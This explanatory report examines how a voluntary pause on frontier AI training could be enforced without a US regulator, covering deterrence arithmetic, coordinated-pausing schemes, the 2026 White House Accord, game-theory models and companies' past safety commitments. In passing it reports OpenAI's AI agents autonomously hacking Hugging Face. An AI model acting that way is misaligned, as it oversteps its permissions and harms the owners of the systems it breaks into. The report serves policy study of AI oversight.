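# How a Voluntary Pause in AI Development Could Be Enforced Without an AI Regulator

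## What a voluntary AI pause is and what enforcing one requires

A voluntary AI pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development that companies promise or agree to without being legally required to. The best-known early proposal was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a halt. In September 2026, leaders of four of the largest AI developers endorsed slower progress, all within nine hours of one another. All four companies are American, and the United States has no AI regulator that could hold them to a promise to slow down.

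The models at issue are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and altering the numbers until the network performs well. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge, and later stages shape its behavior and sharpen particular skills. Compute is the computing power this requires and the chips that supply it. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer users or do other work. The same chips can often handle training and inference, so a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models and use them to work on designing the next one.

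### Pauses, slowdowns and delays

A pause stops a defined activity, while pacing slows the rate at which developers produce more capable models. The companies have mostly been talking about pacing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports pacing but opposes a pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability and added that "Progress will still seem fast". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

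For some critics, the whole dispute is over whether to slow down or stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow to 50, while Häggström would stop the car. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Whichever of them is right about the danger, a halt is easier to enforce than a slowdown. Enforcing a halt means establishing whether a training run above an agreed size took place, but showing that a developer is going too fast requires an agreed speed for comparison.

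A delay in release comes after training, so the developer can keep studying the model, use it inside the company and release it later. On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", which would be a much larger step than withholding one from customers.

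A single company can also make promises to itself and the public. Anthropic made two at the end of November. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors. It also delayed pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports. The six-week delay meets the definition of a pause, since a defined activity stops for a stated time. But Anthropic wrote the terms, judges its own compliance and can change its mind without anyone's consent. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has accepted alone. Much of that gap is probably because a company that waits by itself loses ground to rivals every day, which is also the main argument for a pause that several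 companies accept together.

### The five parts of enforcement

Companies that accept the same terms are signatories, and conduct that the terms forbid is a breach. Enforcement means detecting a breach, ruling on it and imposing a consequence. It requires five things: terms precise enough to make clear what counts as a breach, a way to detect one, a ruling on whether one occurred, a consequence that outweighs the gain from cheating, and the authority to impose it. To see what each one does, suppose three companies agree on January 1 that none of them will begin a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP before July 1, and one of them begins such a run in March.

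Suppose first that the agreement set no numerical limit, and the three companies had promised only to avoid "dangerously large" training runs. The company could reply that its run is large but safe. Its rivals might disagree, but they could not show that it had broken the agreement. The 2023 open letter had the same weakness, since it did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4".

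Even with the number restored, the signatories need a way to detect violations. A training run happens inside data centers that may also be serving millions of users, and little of it is visible from outside. Without verification, which means gathering evidence on whether everyone is keeping to the terms, the run in March goes unnoticed. The other two signatories might also suspect a run that never happened and start their own as insurance, so a pause can collapse even if no one cheated first.

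If an employee then leaks a memo about the run, the company can answer that there were two separate runs, each just under the limit, and that the rest of the activity was inference. This might be true. A judge all three accept has to examine the records and decide. Otherwise, the argument will continue in the press until the pause expires in July, with the question still open.

Say the judge finds a breach and the agreed fine is $100 million. Whether that deters anyone is a matter of arithmetic. Write *G* for what the company gains by cheating, *C* for the cost of the consequence, and *p* for the probability that someone detects the breach and the judge rules against it. Cheating is a bad bet only when

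*p* × *C* > *G*.

If a few months' lead is worth $10 billion and the chance of getting caught is one in two, the consequence has to cost a company more than $20 billion to deter it. A $100 million fine would be far too small. The consequence need not be money, and losing access to chips or customers could cost a company far more than most fines. Better detection can replace harsher penalties up to a point, because doubling *p* halves the *C* that the signatories need.

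Finally, enforcement requires an enforcer, a body with the authority to rule on a breach and impose the consequence. Suppose the two companies that kept to the pause announce that the third owes $30 billion, and the third refuses to pay. Nothing happens unless a contract lets a court or an arbitrator collect the money, or a statute empowers an agency to act. The enforcer need not be a government agency, but its power has to come from a source that the offending company cannot simply withdraw from.

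### Coordinated pausing

The invented agreement ran from one date to another. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a pause that starts when a test turns up something dangerous, and that spreads from the company that found it to the rest. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers evaluate their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
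3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related activities of their own.
4. Developers analyze the capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company stops developing the model and notifies its competitors, who stop work on models that might acquire the same skill. They all study how the skill arose and how to block it, and resume training when new tests show that the safeguards work. The companies don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is in general. A developer that expects its models to pass every test would expect to lose little by signing the agreement, and one that expects failures has reason to want its rivals bound as well.

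Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which differ in how they are enforced. In the loosest, pausing is entirely voluntary, and public pressure holds developers to it. In a firmer version, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any one model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the evaluations and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

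Each version of the scheme adds parts of enforcement that the previous one lacked. Public pressure provides only a consequence, and its size is uncertain. It leaves detection to the developer, which has a strong reason not to look very hard, because if it finds a dangerous capability it must report it, halt its own work and take the blame for halting everyone else's. The shared auditor removes much of this problem by doing the testing in the developer's place. Only the legal duty is backed by public authority. Alaga and Schuett judged the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, antitrust law above all. The scheme also depends entirely on the tests, because a capability they fail to elicit never triggers a pause.

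### The statements of September 12

Three years later, the industry's leaders took up a much looser version of the idea. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, an open-source repository, and other incidents had come to light afterwards. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, traces these events and gives Amodei's two stated reasons for acting: models were increasingly able to build their own successors, and safety incidents were accumulating, some of them at Anthropic. Amodei argued that even a couple of years of pacing would give researchers time to reduce the risk.

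Amodei's essay, published on September 12, proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would embed outside safety evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would work with their governments to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with matters in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step.

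Three AI executives replied quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay was published. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said, "The details need working through."

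None of the four leaders named a rate of progress, a size of training run or a date, though an enforceable agreement would consist mostly of such details. Altman came closest to a concrete commitment, saying that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and that it need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An antitrust lawsuit followed. The ABC News report lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Donald Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had himself written that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects allowed.

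David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know the statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the firms they are supposed to restrain. This was an uncharitable reading of their motives but a reasonable enough test, since a company gives up very little by publicly supporting a slowdown until it has to slow down.

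### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, on September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the Accord means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Trump had signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records.

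The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they must keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company addresses what they find. The companies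 also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" without defining the term, but his other remarks that day make the meaning fairly clear. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw in the industry and compared the document to a constitution. The obligation therefore rests on the signatories' honor and reputation, and a company that broke it would face disapproval. Trump did promise that if people misused frontier models, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to do it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The agencies he named pursue crimes and foreign threats,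 which do not include training a very capable model.

### The Accord against the five parts

The Accord does not include a pause. A signatory could comply fully while training larger models faster than before, so even strict enforcement would not require a slowdown. The Accord is still worth comparing with the five parts because it is the closest thing the industry has to a joint commitment associated with the US government, and a future pause might well reuse its mechanisms.

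Some of its terms are clearer than others. A company with neither an outside auditor nor an independent board committee would plainly be in breach. It is harder to show that a company lacks "robust internal controls", or that its controls fail to operate "as intended" when the company decides what they are intended to do. The text sets no capability or compute threshold at which anything has to stop.

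The Accord is strongest on detection. An internal team and an external auditor, both reporting to the company's own board, could discover a lot. Amodei regards the external layer as similar to his own first step, though an auditor can assess controls with much less access than an employee has. The published commitments don't require anyone to tell the government, the public or the other signatories what the auditor found, so a rival deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain would learn little.

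No one has the job of deciding whether a company, say Meta, has fallen short of what it promised the other five. Each board committee deals with its own company. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and of naming an overseer, but the text gives no such body the power to rule that a company is in breach.

Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and the text names no penalty. The remaining deterrent is embarrassment, which companies would weigh against very large sums. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports from the same week that Anthropic saw a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking money at roughly $1.4 trillion. At that scale, reputational damage can cost a company a lot of money, since customers and investors react to scandal.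 But nobody can say beforehand how much, and a company about to overtake its rivals may expect success to repair its reputation.

No one has the authority to enforce a pause. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of its measures. Several signatories presented it as a beginning, including Zuckerberg, who spoke to reporters, and Amodei, who called it "a start" and said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

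Two more documents appeared that autumn, but neither established a joint halt. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement that the Dutch government published on November 10, announces an ambition to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted the Dumfries House Principles in early December, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. As of December 5, 2026, the leading developers had announced no agreement with one another to pause.

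### What federal bodies cannot do

If AI companies did sign a pause agreement, no federal agency would be responsible for enforcing it. No statute gives a federal body general power to require a license before a company trains a frontier model. Nor can any agency limit the compute or capability of a model in training, order a company to abandon a run because the model looks too dangerous, or send inspectors into a laboratory to see what it is building. Agencies can act against particular wrongs such as fraud and hacking, and they control exports of advanced chips, but those powers affect training only indirectly. The closest the government came to direct oversight was an October 2023 executive order in which President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The order did not require companies to get permission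 for their runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The administration does not want the missing powers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and the vice president favored working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress could create such powers over the president's objections only with large majorities, and it has not found any consensus. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier report from the House's own AI task force. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a compulsory pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei's November essay outlines a milder law, with mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators,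 a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and provisions for pacing the frontier. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already covers part of this by requiring large frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risks. No such law requires the speed limit or the pacing, and Anthropic's first steps toward them are voluntary.

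## Why companies might break a pause, and how they have kept past promises

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard when both men say they want it. The answer depends in large part on what a company would do if it were certain its rivals were keeping their word.

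### Two games with the same moves

Suppose companies A and B have both promised to pause, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or keep training. The tables below use made-up scores to show how well each outcome suits each company, with A's score first. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
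| **A trains** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by training. If B trains, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by training. A therefore does better by training, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both train and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping their promises.

Swapping the 3s and the 4s produces an assurance game, in which each company prefers a joint pause to a lead won by cheating. A company might have this preference if it thought the race could end in a disaster that would destroy its own business too.

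| Assurance game | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A trains** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to pause if B pauses and to train if B trains. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing earns A an average of 4*q*, and training earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Pausing is better whenever *q* is above one half. Good verification can raise each company's confidence that the other will pause above that level, so it may be all the enforcement this agreement needs.

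The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 3*q* for pausing and 1 + 3*q* for training, so training has the higher payoff by 1 at every value of *q*. A would still gain by cheating even if it had inspectors in all of B's data centers. Verification helps here only if someone can use the evidence to impose a penalty that lowers the cheater's payoff by more than 1.

### Which game the companies are in

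Journalists usually choose the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that label in its July coverage of "Pacing the Frontier", a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone. In June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to companies that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

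All of this is also true of an assurance game. Pausing alone scores 0 in both tables, so we can't tell which game applies from companies' reluctance to go first. That depends on whether a company would break the pause while its rivals kept it. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said in January, their companies would not, at least while those two are in charge.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first table misdescribes the situation. It presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest because haste leaves less room for caution and for society to adapt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites scholars who reach a similar conclusion about states and call the race between them a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game.

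In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can each expect 59 points over a whole race. Two who always develop unsafely can each expect 68 points before accounting for the risk of losing everything. If that happens with probability *p*, their expected score falls to 68 × (1 − *p*), so both would do better by developing safely when *p* is above about 13 percent. Even then, the unsafe move earns more points within any single round, so players are still tempted to choose it.

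A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), works out the cutoffs for firms that can watch and respond to one another. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end all profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. The model summarizes the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give an all-out race the same value as it has under the actual risk.

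- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. Neither can gain from a permanent joint slowdown, because both earn more by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing sustains itself and permanent racing does not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

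With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms are in an assurance game, and they keep to the slower path because any departure would set off a race.

That threat works only if the rival notices the departure. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models stay hidden until release, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, a firm gains by cheating once detection takes longer than a critical delay, even though both firms still prefer joint pacing to a joint race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Companies do keep models to themselves for long stretches, so slow detection could put even firms that sincerely want a pause in this position.

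The model has only two firms, and they agree on how dangerous the technology is, while real companies disagree. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely may believe the first table describes its situation, while a more worried rival believes the second does. An agreement that includes both has to be strong enough to keep the less worried company from breaking it.

### What it takes to deter a breach

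The simple condition for deterrence, *p* × *C* > *G* (the chance of getting caught, times the penalty, exceeds the gain), left out one cost of cheating. A company that breaks a pause may also lose its rivals' cooperation later on. Call the value of that expected loss *V*, already reduced to allow for the chance that the rivals never find out. Cheating is then a bad bet when

*p* × *C* + *V* > *G*.

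Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by breaking a pause, about 0.1 percent of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic reportedly had in sight in September. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's transparency law allows for one violation, would leave the company $1.999 billion ahead even if detection were certain. If detection were 50 percent likely and the company had nothing else to lose, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it, because half the penalty must be more than the $2 billion gain.

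| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if *V* = 0 | Penalty needed if *V* = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $10 billion |

If *V* is above $2 billion, the company keeps the pause without any fine. Agreements without an enforcer sometimes last this way, but it is unreliable. When a pause has a fixed end date, companies have little cooperation left to lose in its final weeks. A company that expects to win the race outright may not care what its rivals think of it afterwards. Large fines are limited by what a company can pay, and a young company that has spent its investors' money on chips may be unable to pay $20 billion.

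The choice between better detection and harsher penalties also affects how much access outsiders need. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the government require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to serving outside customers. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify compliance if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, but it would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

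### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies often say they would pause if others did. In an assurance game this is a natural promise, because it commits a company to what it already wants to do. But if two companies each promise to pause only after the other has, both can keep training indefinitely without breaking their promises.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same standoff in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot start again and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Faster monitoring shortens the wait, but it also means that a firm loses less by waiting. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only further improvement restores it. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they race until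 disaster strikes.

A common start date means no company has to pause before the others, but exit clauses tied to rivals' conduct can still end the agreement later. Suppose three companies pause for six months, and each may leave if it sees credible evidence of cheating. Nobody cheats, but each company has a 5 percent chance every month of receiving a convincing false alarm. The chance of no false alarm in all 18 company-months is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 percent, so there is about a 60 percent chance that a company leaves even though everyone was complying. Once that company resumes training, the other two have real evidence and can leave as well.

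A company that is tired of the pause also has a motive to believe, on weak evidence, that another company has broken it. The agreement could let signatories leave only after a neutral judge confirms a breach, which would prevent many exits over false alarms. But honest companies would have to keep pausing while the judge deliberates and a cheat gains a lead. They would probably accept a wait of days more readily than one of months.

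### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies had made promises to the White House before the Accord. In July 2023, seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive check of whether the companies had kept these commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

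The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but the six are also among the largest developers, so they have more staff to document their work and face more public scrutiny.

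Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that a thief would need to copy to steal a model. They scored 17 percent on average, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds.) Their second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want to advertise capable models.

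These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would get a zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta received credit for protecting children through its work with two charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The 53 percent could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of conduct, and nobody can say which because the White House set up no system to monitor the commitments or report on them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance. They also suggest that each company publish a report after six months, which the 2026 Accord does not require.

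### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next promises came much closer to a pause. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated May 21, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

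Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated review by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies, or 60 percent of the signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also undated, lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies may have published a policy since.

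Publishing a document was easy, and anyone can check that a company did it. The promise not to develop a model is much harder to test. Each company chooses its own thresholds, measures its own models against them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so it could keep training for years without breaking its own rules.

### Anthropic's pause clause

Anthropic had made a promise of this kind before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic removed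 that commitment in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so the company could not count on governments to get its rivals to follow. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

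Competition is a major reason companies might break a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company called this a collective action problem. It also wrote that the situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew its promise in anticipation of the problem.

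An appendix replaces the old clause with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It may stop delaying when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, where a pause would hurt it most and the danger might well be greatest. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

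In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary on the change, thezvi reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. A supporter of the new version replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The supporter is right about the wording. Because the company could change the rule before it had any effect, the old clause could never have worked as an enforceable pause.

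Anthropic had already weakened its commitments in smaller ways. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level's security to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that such insiders mattered little to the threats in question. That may be correct, but nobody outside the company had to agree. Some later changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, the trust that helps govern Anthropic gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

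### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have kept some of their past promises. Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect when its policy called for them, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that these frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei writes that the outside evaluators Anthropic promised in September to admit had begun work by November.

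Companies have also accepted delays that no agreement required. Sam Altman said that the July hacking incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI is putting off its public stock offering this year while it continues its safety efforts. An alarmed company will evidently give up time and perhaps money. But OpenAI chose when to stop and resume, so neither case shows whether it would keep to a pause once it was no longer alarmed.

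Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for his theory of how good conduct can spread. A company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it is workable, and market pressure leads its rivals to copy it. In hiring, for example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, though this is a chief executive's account of his own company.

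The mechanism is plausible for a filter or a published policy, because a rival can copy either one and keep training. To copy a pause, a rival would have to stop training, and if it doesn't, it gains ground. Anthropic found the third level of safeguards manageable but doubts that it could meet the higher ones without collective action. Amodei himself notes a tension in the theory, because a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A long pause would use up the company's lead and the influence that comes with it. In his September plan, Amodei accordingly committed Anthropic to acting alone only on evaluators, not on the rate of progress.

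In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei, Karpf writes, was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any of them that got in its way. The history of the scaling policy lends some support to that last point. Karpf proposes government enforcement backed by the threat of severe fines, which would change the incentives for every company at once, including those that Anthropic could not inspire to follow its example.

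## Pause terms that can be checked

Severe fines change a company's incentives only if someone can show that the company broke the rule, and some rules are much easier to check than others. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the obstacle to pacing is that no one knows what the word means or how to carry it out. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also find the term vague. They propose that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, set a threshold for each, and encourage companies to shift people and chips to safer work.

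Since the summer, researchers and AI executives have proposed several terms that are more precise. Some limit the uses of a company's chips or the age of the models that help with research. Others limit how capable or dangerous a model may be. The oldest idea is to limit the size of training runs.

### A cap on training compute

If an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, an inspector has one number to estimate:

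training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

A training run breaches the pause if its total computation exceeds the limit. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each of which performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. A run that long leaves many traces, such as scheduling records, electricity use and saved copies of the half-trained model.

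A cap on the compute used in a training run is ambiguous unless it defines what counts as part of the run. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on later training stages, on data generated by other models, and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A cap on pretraining alone would not limit any of these. If the cap covers them too, its terms have to specify whether a new model's total includes the compute an older model used to generate its training data, and whether ten rounds of later training count as one run or ten.

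Research can also continue under a cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP. That is a millionth of the cap in the example, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A cap would still obstruct some important methods, because researchers can confirm their value only in large experiments.

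The rest of the research would pile up unused until training resumed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a burst of progress after the pause, and that China could steal the methods in the meantime.

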